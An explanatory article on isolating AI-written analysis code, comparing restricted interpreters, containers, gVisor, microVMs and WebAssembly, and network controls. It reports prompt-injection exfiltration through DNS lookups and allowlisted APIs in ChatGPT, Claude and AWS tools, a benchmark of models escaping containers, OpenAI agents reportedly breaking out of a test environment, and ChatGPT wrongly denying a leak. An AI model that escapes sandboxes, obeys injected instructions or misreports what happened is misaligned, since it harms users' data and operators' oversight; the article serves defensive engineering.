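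Starlark is a small language of this kind that Google developed for its build tool, Bazel. It looks much like Python, but the core language cannot open files, contact other computers or read the clock. A program can do these things only if the application running it supplies functions for them. In its standard form, Starlark also has no recursion or unbounded loops, so every program eventually finishes, although a badly written one could still take a very long time.

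Pydantic, a company known for its Python data-validation library, released Monty in 2026 for running code written by language models. Monty interprets a subset of Python and is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors. A program running in Monty can reach files, environment variables (settings that often hold credentials) and the network only through functions the developer provides.

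Security engineers call a power handed over in this way a capability. An ordinary Python program can open files because its process can, so the developer has to take that ability away, whereas in Starlark or Monty the developer has to grant it. The insurer could supply one function that returns the complaints and another that draws a chart from a small table. A hijacked program could still miscount the late payments or draw a misleading chart, but it could not open an internal document, because no chain of links between objects would lead it to a function for opening files.

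Such a design is only as secure as the functions the developer supplies. A function that fetches any web address brings back the risks of network access, much as Semantic Kernel's file-copying helper let injected instructions reach the host. For full Python, *Autonomous AI agents a hidden risk in insecure smolagents CodeAgent usage*, from the security firm NCC Group, similarly recommends limiting generated code to jobs such as logic, mathematics, text handling and calling tools, and writing specific tools with built-in constraints for anything that involves a database or the internet.

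The interpreter can also have bugs, and its process still has the ambient authority that the language lacks. Small interpreters come closer to Stinner's standard because they have much less code to audit. But Monty is new, so attackers have had far less time to look for flaws in it than in Python. For hostile input, it would be sensible to run either interpreter inside an external sandbox too.

The main drawback is that neither Starlark nor Monty can load pandas, NumPy or Matplotlib, the usual Python libraries for tables, numerical work and charts, because these rely on compiled code written for the standard Python interpreter. At its release, Monty also lacked most of Python's standard library. The model would have to write its own code to group complaints by month, which is easy enough for 2,000 rows, but doing the same for a regression over several million rows would be slow and error-prone.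 Models are also trained on far more code that uses pandas than code that avoids it, so they are likely to try features that Starlark and Monty lack and need several attempts.

A small language may well be the better choice for an assistant that answers a predictable range of questions, because a developer can supply the missing operations as functions. Open-ended analysis needs Python's libraries, so it requires running full Python and protecting the system from outside the language.

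### What an import list is good for

Inside such a sandbox, an import list still prevents accidents, because code that oversteps by mistake isn't designed to get around the list. If a model writes code, unprompted, to email the finished chart or tidy up a folder, that code often imports a library the analysis doesn't need. The import fails with an error message, and the model rewrites its program.

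A short list of allowed imports can also reduce the number of packages in the sandbox, and with it the risk that one of them is compromised. But the developer has to leave the unused packages out of the sandbox altogether. If they are installed but forbidden, a program that gets around the list can still load them.

Fixing library versions makes results easier to repeat. If the insurer reruns its complaint count in six months, a newer version of pandas might read mixed-format dates differently and change the monthly totals. Hugging Face recommends few dependencies and fixed package versions for sandboxes. Results can still differ if a program uses random numbers or the current date, both of which smolagents permits by default. A developer who needs identical results has to fix those as well, or use a language like Starlark that leaves them out.

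Rejected imports are also worth recording. If a program meant to count late payments tries to import a networking library, the cause may be an innocent mistake, but someone should probably check the file the program was reading.

The list of allowed imports shouldn't be so short that it obstructs ordinary analysis. A model that can't import a common statistics library will waste several runs on workarounds, and users will press the developer to add libraries one at a time. NCC Group warns that widening smolagents' import list can lead to serious vulnerabilities, which is true where the list is the main defence. Inside a strong external sandbox, allowing a statistics library adds little risk, because the sandbox limits file and network access and the program can't change those limits from within Python.

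## Containers, microVMs and WebAssembly

When the insurer's program reads the complaints file, pandas calls Python, Python makes a system call, and a kernel checks the request and fetches the data. A sandbox outside the language controls that last step, so it applies equally to the model's own code, a compiled library and a program that has escaped every restriction in the interpreter.

Cardoso's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* sorts the options into four families, which differ mainly in what software handles system calls. Containers use the host's kernel, gVisor uses a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and microVMs use a second full kernel. WebAssembly programs can't make system calls. These differences largely determine which flaw an attacker needs to escape the sandbox.

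### Containers share the host's kernel

A container is a group of ordinary processes on which Linux imposes several limits. Namespaces give the group its own list of processes, users and network connections, so a program inside can't refer to those outside. Control groups cap the container's memory and processor time. The container also gets its own file tree, and a filter called seccomp rejects system calls that aren't on an approved list.

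*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the system call filter as the most important of these for security, because code in a container calls the host's kernel directly and the filter determines how much of that kernel it can reach. But a strict filter breaks software. The paper reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. The developer of an analysis tool can't predict which libraries a question will require, so the filter usually has to be permissive.

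A bug in the kernel code behind any permitted call can break the boundary. Every container on the machine uses the same kernel, so *Tracekit Box* (2026) calls a kernel bug in one container "a bug in all of them". Moore and Zenla find in *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) that container escapes usually include a kernel exploit. They work for Edera, which makes a competing product, but Agache and colleagues describe the same dependence on a single kernel. An attacker may not need a bug if an operator has started the container with privileges that an analysis program never uses.

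Containers are popular because they add little overhead. Moore and Zenla measured a start-up time of 381 milliseconds for Docker, and a program inside then calculates at full speed. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) found that a plain container allocated 50 MiB of memory more than twice as fast as the alternatives tested, including gVisor and Firecracker.

Sharing a kernel also lets containers slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one sandbox for 80 minutes and started another memory-intensive one beside it every ten minutes, up to seven. The container slowed as its neighbours competed for the same kernel locks, which prevent two processes from changing the same data at once. A Firecracker microVM in the same test did not slow down.

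### gVisor adds a substitute kernel

Google's gVisor places a program called the Sentry between the container and the host. The Sentry is written from scratch in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, and reproduces much of what Linux does, including memory management, file systems and networking. When the insurer's program makes a system call to read the complaints, the Sentry handles it with its own code. If the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes a separate system call.

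According to gVisor's *Security Model*, no system call passes directly from the program to the host. The Sentry may make only a restricted set of host calls, and it can't open files or create network connections unless certain settings allow it. A helper process called the Gofer opens files for the Sentry.

To exploit the host's kernel, an attacker usually needs two flaws, one to take over gVisor's Sentry and another in the few host calls the Sentry can make. A bug in how Linux handles a particular system call is unlikely to exist in the Sentry too, because the Sentry handles that call with different code. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) gives Dirty COW, a well-known Linux flaw from 2016, as an example of a vulnerability that gVisor reduces exposure to.

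*G-Fuzz* (2024) found several real vulnerabilities in the Sentry by fuzzing, which means sending a program many generated inputs to see what fails. The version it describes supported 260 system calls, and the code for each one has to be correct.

gVisor also leaves some information exposed. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* points out that it does not necessarily make private copies of files that belong to the host. If two sandboxes read the same library file, the host may keep one copy in memory for both, and a program can measure how quickly a read returns to infer whether someone else has read that part recently. For the insurer, such a side channel would probably reveal which libraries another customer uses, and is unlikely to reveal the text of a complaint. Agache and colleagues likewise advise operators of microVMs to avoid sharing files between them.

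*Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* reports that pure calculation runs as fast in gVisor as in a container. System calls are slower because gVisor intercepts them and handles them in the Sentry. Memory allocation is also slower because gVisor translates memory addresses twice, once for the program and once for the host. An analysis that reads one file and then calculates will hardly be affected, but importing pandas takes longer because it opens many small files. Some software doesn't work at all because it needs Linux features that the Sentry doesn't implement.

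### MicroVMs have a kernel of their own

In a virtual machine, a complete guest kernel handles the program's system calls. The operator assumes an attacker may control this kernel, but the processor's virtualization hardware prevents the guest from reading the host's memory. The guest accesses disks and networks through virtual devices, and a host program called a virtual machine monitor carries out those requests. The monitor relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that operates the virtualization hardware.

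Firecracker is a small monitor that Amazon built for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, and has used there since 2018. It has about 50,000 lines of Rust, while QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. QEMU imitates over 40 devices, including sound and video hardware, but Firecracker provides only disks, network connections, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. Firecracker therefore comes much closer to Stinner's standard of code small enough to audit.

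An ordinary Linux bug gives an attacker control of only the guest kernel. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the processor. Even a flaw in Firecracker may not be enough, because a wrapper called the jailer runs Firecracker under container-style limits, including a filter that permits 24 system calls.

Moore and Zenla object that KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so the whole host kernel remains in the trusted code. They also cite attacks in which a guest gets Firecracker, or the similar Kata Containers, to forward harmful operations to the host. gVisor's developers add that code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that virtualization hardware alone does not make a system secure. Their argument is strong against a large monitor such as QEMU but weaker against Firecracker, which emulates few devices.

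A microVM needs little extra memory. Agache and colleagues measured an overhead of about 3 MB for each Firecracker machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, so one server can run thousands. Disk and network access was slower. A Firecracker guest completed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and carried about 15 gigabits of network traffic a second, compared with 44 for the host alone. These figures date from 2020, and Agache and colleagues expected to improve them. The difference would be too small to notice when analysing 2,000 complaints, but a program searching hundreds of gigabytes might take much longer.

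MicroVMs also need access to the virtualization hardware, which many rented cloud servers lack because they are virtual machines themselves. Moore and Zenla put an Amazon server with that access at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest ordinary one. The comparison is a little unfair, since the larger server can host hundreds of sandboxes, which lets a provider spread the cost over its customers. A company running a few analyses a day would have to pay for the whole server itself.

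A strong kernel boundary does not close openings the operator leaves elsewhere. Amazon's AgentCore runs analysis code in a microVM whose isolation held, but data leaked through the surrounding network. Code inside a virtual machine can also access any folder the host shares with that machine.

### How long a sandbox takes to start

Firecracker's best-known figure is a start-up time of 125 milliseconds, which Agache and colleagues measured with a stripped-down guest kernel and no network connection, stopping when the kernel started its first program. The standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) found that a Firecracker machine took between 700 and 1,300 milliseconds to start inside the frameworks that companies use in production, partly because these frameworks attach an extra disk containing the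 customer's software. Advertised start-up times are comparable only if they are measured to the same point in the start-up process.

Providers can hide the delay by keeping machines ready. Lambda calculates how many it needs using Little's law, a result from queueing theory. The average number of spare machines equals the request rate multiplied by the time it takes to create a machine. At eight requests a second, a creation time of 0.125 seconds requires one spare machine, while 1.3 seconds requires about ten, all of which occupy memory while they wait. The insurer's staff would rarely need more than one spare machine.

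Loading Python's libraries can take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot of the sandbox's memory after libraries such as pandas have loaded, then starting new sandboxes from that snapshot. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this reduced start-up time and total running time. *Readie* contrasts this with methods that let requests share live memory, which can weaken the isolation between them. For example, if one Python process served two employees in turn, the second employee's program might find the first employee's data.

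*Sandlock* (2026) argues that both containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. It restricts a single process using Linux features available to any user, and aims to start in under ten milliseconds. The programs it runs still call the host's kernel, so it shares the main weakness of containers. An agent that runs thousands of tiny programs may benefit from the speed, but in an assistant like the insurer's, the model usually spends several seconds writing the program, so saving a fraction of a second is a poor reason to weaken isolation.

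### WebAssembly and Python in the browser

WebAssembly is a compact format for compiled programs, originally designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly program works in its own block of memory and has no instruction for making a system call. It can affect anything outside that block only by calling functions provided by the runtime, the software that runs it. Starlark and Monty follow the same principle, but WebAssembly applies it to compiled code, including code written in C.

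*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes IronClaw, an agent system that runs some of its tools this way. Its runtime gives a tool access to one workspace folder and to the web addresses on a permitted list.

This boundary can fail if the runtime has a bug that lets a program read or write memory outside its block, or if the developer supplies a function that does too much. Code that escapes from WebAssembly gets whatever access the runtime's process has on the host. Agache and colleagues warn that running several customers' programs in one process makes it harder to resist side-channel attacks such as Spectre, which exploits the way processors guess which instructions to run next. Amazon rejected this kind of isolation for Lambda because customers needed to run any Linux program without converting it first.

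Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, makes WebAssembly practical for data analysis. It comes with versions of NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, so it can run most of the code that models write for tables and charts. Libraries with compiled parts work only if someone has built them for WebAssembly. Python also runs more slowly than it does natively, a program can use at most 4 GB of memory, and a browser has to download many megabytes before the first run, though it can store them for later runs.

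Pyodide also lets Python code call JavaScript. In a browser, that JavaScript can do only what the web page can do, but on a server it can often open files and start programs. n8n's Pyodide flaw, which let users run commands on the host, probably involved this kind of access, since WebAssembly itself has no instruction for starting a program. A developer who uses Pyodide on a server should cut off that access and run the whole runtime inside a container or microVM.

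When Pyodide runs in the employee's browser, the program runs on her computer instead of the provider's server, so it can't reach other customers' data on a shared host. The browser also confines the program to a sandbox that attackers have tested for years and vendors patch often. The file can stay on her computer, although anything the program prints still goes to the model.

However, the code runs in a browser where she is logged in. Hostile code that runs as part of the assistant's own page may be able to read her conversation and send requests in her name. The developer can prevent this by running the code in a separate frame, which the browser treats as a different website where she isn't logged in. A laptop may also struggle with large files, and the insurer can't control how fast or well maintained each employee's computer is.

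### Which boundary hosted tools use

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the largest providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while open-source agents and tools on developers' own machines mostly use standard Docker containers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also calls Docker the most common approach.

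E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, uses Firecracker, and its machines start in under 200 milliseconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. OpenAI documents a virtual machine for its analysis tool. Anthropic documents only a container, which may or may not run inside a virtual machine. Anthropic also publishes sandbox-runtime, a separate program that confines an agent on a user's own computer. According to *Tracekit Box*, it uses the operating system's sandboxing features and a network traffic filter.

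Product descriptions often give buyers little information about isolation. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's newer Sandbox Agents by their file system, command line, installed packages and snapshots, and Google's code execution service by its network perimeter and its limit of 1,000 runs a minute. These details help a buyer judge convenience and capacity, but to learn what an attacker would have to break, the buyer needs to ask which kernel handles the program's system calls and who else uses that kernel.

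### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether models can break out of containers. In each of its 18 tasks, the researchers place a container inside a virtual machine, plant a weakness, and hide a short text in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. The model gets a command line, in most tasks with full administrator rights inside the container. The researchers tell it to escape and find the text, but don't tell it which weakness they planted. They rely on the virtual machine, which is a stronger boundary, to confine a model that escapes the container.

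Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software and settings that start a container, and six the kernel. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. In the first runs, each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The table gives the results for the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

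| Difficulty | Tasks | Professional's time | Type of weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Obvious configuration mistakes | High |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Excessive privileges | High |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Known flaws and less obvious privileges | 40% each |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Known flaws in container management | 0% |
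| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | Known flaws that need complex attacks | 0% |

Smaller models did much worse: Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of all its attempts. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, and success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so an attacker can improve the odds cheaply. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for roughly doubled its success on the hard tasks, while GPT-5 hardly benefited. An injected instruction could contain such a hint if the attacker knew something about the sandbox.

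The paper gives two overall success rates for Opus 4.5, 49% among the first results and 56% in a later comparison. The 49% figure fits the table. With five attempts per task, Opus 4.5 could have succeeded at most 30 times on the six easiest tasks and 14 times on the seven at level 3, for a total of 44 out of 90 attempts, or 49%. The 56% figure may be the share of tasks it solved at least once (10 out of 18), although the paper describes it as a share of attempts.

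Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models and raised the token limit 40-fold, to 100 million. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after Opus 4.5 came out, and it solved every task at least once in five attempts. The higher limit may explain some of the improvement, but the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the top models.

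Mythos Preview still failed 14 times, a success rate of about 84% if it made all 90 attempts. In all 14 cases the sandbox had stopped responding. The other new models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, also crashed their sandboxes in roughly half to two-thirds of their failures. The researchers count a crash as a failure because it would end the attack and attract attention, but it is also an outage for the operator. An exploit that crashes the kernel of a shared machine stops every container on it, while the same exploit in a microVM stops only that microVM.

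The benchmark provides little evidence of how often a well-run container would fail. The researchers planted only publicly known weaknesses, did not monitor the container, and instructed the models to escape. A patched container with minimal privileges would have none of the planted weaknesses. But an attacker may know of unpublished flaws, and models are increasingly able to find them. During development, the models found four ways out that the researchers hadn't intended, two of which used default login details on the surrounding virtual machine.

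The results also don't show that microVMs would prevent escapes, because the tests did not cover escapes from a virtual machine to its host. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) notes that no equivalent benchmark covers gVisor or Firecracker. The argument for using them rests on their design, which exposes less of the host, and on years of use at companies such as Amazon.

### When a plain container is enough

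Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which considers the separation in standard containers generally too weak to be a strong boundary on its own. They report that the NCSC recommends, as a minimum, isolation by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges.

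That advice suits a tool that reads text from strangers. For the insurer, the simplest way to follow it is probably to use a hosted tool that gives each session its own microVM.

A plain container is easier to justify when someone reviews the code first, or when an attacker would gain little by escaping. A scientist who reads each program before running it on her own instrument data mainly needs protection from mistakes, such as a loop that fills the memory, and a container limits the damage from those well. It also starts quickly, runs on any cloud server and works with almost all Linux software. But careful review is hard to sustain, and someone who approves 50 programs a day has probably stopped reading them.

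It also depends on what else is on the machine. Before Firecracker, Amazon used virtual machines to separate Lambda customers and containers to separate each customer's programs. The insurer could do something similar by renting a virtual machine solely for analysis, running each session in its own container and replacing the machine regularly. A program that escaped its container could then reach the other sessions on that machine, but not the insurer's other servers or another company's data, unless the machine held credentials for them.

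## Network isolation

If the insurer's sandbox can reach the internet, a hijacked program can send all 2,000 complaints to an outsider, however strong the boundary around the host. Tuttle (2026) therefore argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a complete sandbox has to control the network as well as the machine. Vercel, the cloud company that published the article, sells a sandbox with a configurable firewall, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, Amazon's code interpreter leaked data while its microVM stayed intact, which supports Tuttle's argument.

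Egress is any traffic that leaves a sandbox. It includes ordinary connections, name lookups, and requests that a helper service makes on the sandbox's behalf. Most known leaks from analysis tools used one of the last two routes, which are less obvious.

### Four settings called "no internet"

In the strictest setting, a microVM's monitor provides no virtual network device, so a program inside cannot send data over a network. A container can have its own network namespace with no link to the outside, which has much the same effect. The application then passes in code and files, and collects results, another way, such as through a virtual disk or a direct channel to the host.

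Leaving out the network device also protects the host. In October 2026 the security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed a flaw in the part of the host's Linux kernel that handles network packets from virtual machines, and used it to break out of Firecracker. The flaw was not in Firecracker itself or in KVM. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, he ran Firecracker with full administrator rights and without its jailer, which is not how companies should run it, and Amazon said the flaw did not affect its own services. A virtual machine with no network device could not have sent the packets the attack needed.

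Some sandboxes have a network device and a firewall that rejects connections, but programs inside can still look up domain names. When BeyondTrust researchers told Amazon's sandbox to open an address on a server they were monitoring, the command failed, but the server's log showed that the lookup had arrived. A developer who had checked only whether a web page would load would have concluded that the sandbox was fully isolated.

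An allowlist specifies the only destinations that a program may contact. An operator can enforce it by routing the sandbox's traffic through a proxy, which makes connections on the program's behalf and refuses any that aren't on the list. Vercel's filter runs on the host, outside the microVM, so even code with administrator rights inside the microVM can't switch it off. Linux redirects outgoing connections and DNS lookups to the filter whether or not the program is configured to use it.

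A much weaker arrangement, which can look almost the same from inside the sandbox, specifies the proxy only through environment variables. Most networking libraries use these settings, but a program can ignore them and try to connect directly. If nothing outside the sandbox blocks that attempt, the allowlist restricts only programs that use the proxy.

Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, found variables of this kind in Claude's sandbox, and the proxy refused the addresses he tried. An operator may use these variables to direct ordinary programs to a proxy whose use a firewall enforces, so their presence alone is not a flaw. But the refusals don't show what would happen to a program that ignored the variables.

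| Setting | Direct connection to an outsider | Lookup of an outsider's domain | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network device | Impossible | Impossible | No other path through the host |
| Connections blocked, lookups on | Blocked | Gets out | Nobody using lookups to carry data |
| Allowlist enforced from outside | Blocked | Blocked if the list covers lookups too | The filter and every permitted service |
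| Proxy settings only | Open to a program that ignores them | Usually gets out | The program's cooperation |

A developer can weaken network isolation by accident. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation describes a `deny-all` mode that blocks DNS lookups as well as connections. But if a developer allows only a range of IP addresses, perhaps to reach an internal database, the sandbox can look up any domain name. Domain rules and address rules also apply independently, so a very broad address range makes a narrow list of allowed domains ineffective. If the developer sets no policy, the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default.

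### How a lookup carries data

A DNS lookup passes through a chain of servers, from a resolver that usually belongs to the cloud provider to the server responsible for the domain. The domain's owner chooses this last server and can record every query it receives, including queries for names that don't exist. A program can therefore send data to an attacker by putting it in a name under the attacker's domain and looking up that name.

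A firewall that blocks connections to unknown hosts doesn't stop code from leaking data through DNS queries, because the sandbox contacts only the provider's resolver. The resolver then forwards the queries to outside servers, as it normally would for any lookup.

DNS lookups can also carry data into the sandbox. The answer to a lookup normally contains a numeric address, which the domain's owner can choose so that it encodes part of an instruction. A program in the sandbox can receive commands through repeated lookups, run them and send back the results in further lookups. Security engineers call this DNS tunnelling. It is far slower than an ordinary connection, but fast enough to send a password or a short summary of a document.

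An operator can prevent leaks through DNS lookups by giving the sandbox no resolver, or one that answers only for permitted names. A proxy can also look up names for sandboxed programs, but it must check each name against the allowlist first, because the lookup alone can leak data. Blocking known malicious domains is weaker, since an attacker can register a new one in minutes. Monitoring for large numbers of strange names can catch the theft of a lot of data but may miss a single password sent in a few lookups.

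### ChatGPT's data analysis runtime

OpenAI says ChatGPT's data analysis environment cannot make direct outbound requests, and Willison wrote in September 2025 that it had "no access to the internet at all". Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) reported that the environment blocked ordinary connections but could still look up domain names.

The attack needed one malicious prompt. People often copy prompts from websites that promise better results or free premium features, so an attacker could publish one with hidden instructions. After a user pasted it, each new message in the conversation could leak more data. The attacker could write the prompt to leak the user's messages, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions. Conclusions suit a slow channel particularly well because they can be short, and a two-line summary of a 40-page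 contract may be more useful to an attacker than the full text.

The researchers also built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with instructions and files chosen by its creator, to act as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received an ordinary-looking assessment. The name and the assessment also reached the researchers' server. When a custom GPT sends data to an outside service in the approved way, the user first sees a dialog showing the destination and the data, but no dialog appeared for the lookups.

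When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently replied that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location. Check Point Research explains that the model assumed the environment could not send data out, and so did not recognise the lookups as a transfer. A model has no record of network traffic unless someone gives it one. ChatGPT would probably have given the same answer whether or not data had left, so its denial is worthless as evidence. To find out, an investigator needs logs that the provider keeps outside the sandbox.

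The same channel let the researchers run commands inside the container and receive the results without any of it appearing in the conversation.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the report came out.

In both demonstrations the malicious instructions had some authority because they came from a prompt the user had pasted or the setup of a GPT the user had chosen. A sentence in an uploaded file has less authority, but a model may still follow it. *Claude Code*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a 2025 flaw in Anthropic's coding agent. Text in a file the agent was analysing made it read a settings file, which often holds passwords and keys, and send data from that file out in a lookup. The agent was running commands on a developer's computer, not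 in a hosted sandbox.

### Amazon's "Sandbox" mode

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched AgentCore's code interpreter in August 2025, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). The interpreter has three network modes. Public mode gives code full internet access. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls and must configure. Sandbox mode needs little configuration, and AWS originally described it as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

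BeyondTrust reported on 1 September 2025 that lookups could leave Sandbox mode. AWS reproduced the finding within three days and asked for a full demonstration of two-way traffic. It received this on 20 October and deployed a fix on 1 November. On 17 November it told BeyondTrust that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one, but on 23 December it decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

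Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same opening and reported it on 17 November 2025, the day BeyondTrust learned of the rollback. A link in the sandbox's internal settings had pointed the team towards it. The link was for uploading service logs to S3, Amazon's cloud storage, and a program has to look up a name to reach S3. The researchers first looked up an Amazon address, which worked as they expected, and then google.com, which also worked despite having no connection to Amazon storage. Finally, they sent a short test string to a domain they controlled.

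AWS has said publicly that sandbox mode gives code network access only to S3, and that DNS lookups are enabled so that S3 operations succeed. Customers needed S3 access, and BeyondTrust agrees that it was a key requirement when AWS built the product.

However, reaching S3 requires lookups only for S3's own names, so a resolver that refused all others would have been enough. The rule would have had to cover many names, because S3 addresses often include the name of the customer's storage bucket. AWS's eventual remedy suggests that it could separate storage access from open lookups, but the earlier rollback suggests that doing so was harder than it sounds.

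AWS corrected its false description of Sandbox mode to state that the interpreter can use S3 and "perform DNS resolution". This is accurate but of little help to customers who don't know that DNS lookups can carry data. AWS advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode with a DNS firewall. That is sound advice, but it requires them to configure private connections to each service, network rules and a list of permitted names, and they had presumably chosen Sandbox mode partly to avoid such work. Unit 42 warns that some customers may also have granted the interpreter broader permissions because they believed the original description.

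### What an allowlist lets through

Filtering lookups closes one channel, but if the sandbox can also contact a few approved services, its safety depends on what those services let a hostile program do. In September 2025, Claude's allowlist contained two Anthropic addresses, GitHub and the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages. Willison suspected at the time that GitHub alone offered many ways to leak data, which was reasonable because anyone can store files there.

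Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, published in October 2025, describes a leak that Rehberger found through the first entry on the allowlist. Claude's sandbox could contact Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses the company's services. Its Files API stores files in a customer's account, but nothing required the sandbox to use the logged-in user's account. A hijacked program could therefore present an attacker's key and upload files to the attacker's account. The allowlist permitted this traffic because its destination was Anthropic.

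In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude retrieved the user's most recent conversation through its memory feature, saved it as a file and uploaded it. One upload could hold 30 MB, enough for a thief to take the insurer's whole complaints file. The attack worked on the first attempt. Claude then refused later versions as suspicious until Rehberger disguised the instructions better. Claude's refusals delayed the attacker, but the network setting would have allowed the upload every time.

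Anthropic closed his report of 25 October within an hour, saying that model safety problems were out of scope. Five days later it confirmed that leaks of this kind were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error. In January 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how the security firm Prompt Armor had used the same route in another Anthropic product.

Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This is the right remedy, but a filter that checks only the destination's name can't enforce it, because the account key is inside the encrypted request. A proxy has to decrypt the traffic, check the key and encrypt the request again, which Vercel's firewall can do for chosen destinations. The operator must then protect a proxy that handles decrypted traffic, and some programs will fail to connect because they don't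 trust its certificate.

The same problem affects any service where outsiders can have accounts. A rule that permits all of S3 also permits an attacker's bucket, so the rule should permit only the insurer's bucket. Anthropic's documentation also advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Willison thought this unfairly passed the problem to users. Monitoring is also impractical for analysis, since a program can upload a file before the employee has time to read the code and stop it.

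A filter can also let data reach a site that isn't on its permitted list. For an ordinary permitted site, Vercel's filter reads the unencrypted name that a program gives at the start of a secure connection. Vercel warns that the program can give a permitted name there and ask for a different site inside the encrypted request. If one provider hosts both sites and doesn't reject the mismatch, the request can reach the unlisted site. Many providers do reject it, and Vercel recommends permitting narrow addresses whose servers host nothing else.

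In October 2026 the security startup AIR found a less obvious gap in the same product. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, describes how a program in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. The filter correctly identified that server as approved, but in processing the certificate, the server would contact an attacker-controlled server and pass on the data. AIR's co-founder called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had told his team it needed time to work out a fix.

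AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but couldn't rule it out. The technique presumably works only if an approved server handles certificates in the necessary way, so a sandbox with two approved destinations is less exposed than one with 200, and a sandbox with none is not exposed.

Simpler errors can undermine an allowlist too. Tuttle mentions products where an empty list permits everything, and cases where the software that checks a name interprets it differently from the software that makes the connection. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that Docker Sandboxes did not properly enforce the approved destinations for users' credentials until a patch on 30 November 2026.

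A service on the allowlist may itself be flawed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in a software repository service to get from a closed test environment to the internet. Package services are an obvious weak point because they both accept requests from the sandbox and fetch software from the internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that code able to take over an allowed destination can reach whatever that destination can reach, whereas developers usually consider only what data each destination might receive.

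An operator who needs a package service can limit this risk by restricting the service's connections. If the service can reach only the official registries, a program that takes control of it gains much less than open internet access. A safer service holds copies of approved packages and has no internet connection while analyses are running, but someone has to update the copies on a schedule, through a separate connection that the sandbox can't use.

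### What full isolation costs

Tuttle argues that cutting off network access completely makes many workloads impractical, because an agent may need to copy a code repository, install a library, call a model or query a database. Coding agents do most of these things every day, but an analysis tool can often do without them because it needs only a file, some libraries and a way to return the result.

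When a sandbox has no network access, users are most likely to notice that they can't install packages. Claude immediately installed a Python package for working with databases when Willison asked, which ChatGPT's sandbox could not do. Installing packages is convenient when a file is in an unusual format, but anyone can publish a package, and installing one often runs its author's code.

Software that installs packages can also have flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two that BeyondTrust found in the helper that installs packages for AgentCore's code interpreter. Someone who could influence a package name could make the helper run a command in the sandbox. AWS replaced its list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust got around that too. AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1 and now advises developers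 not to pass package names from untrusted sources or from a model to the helper.

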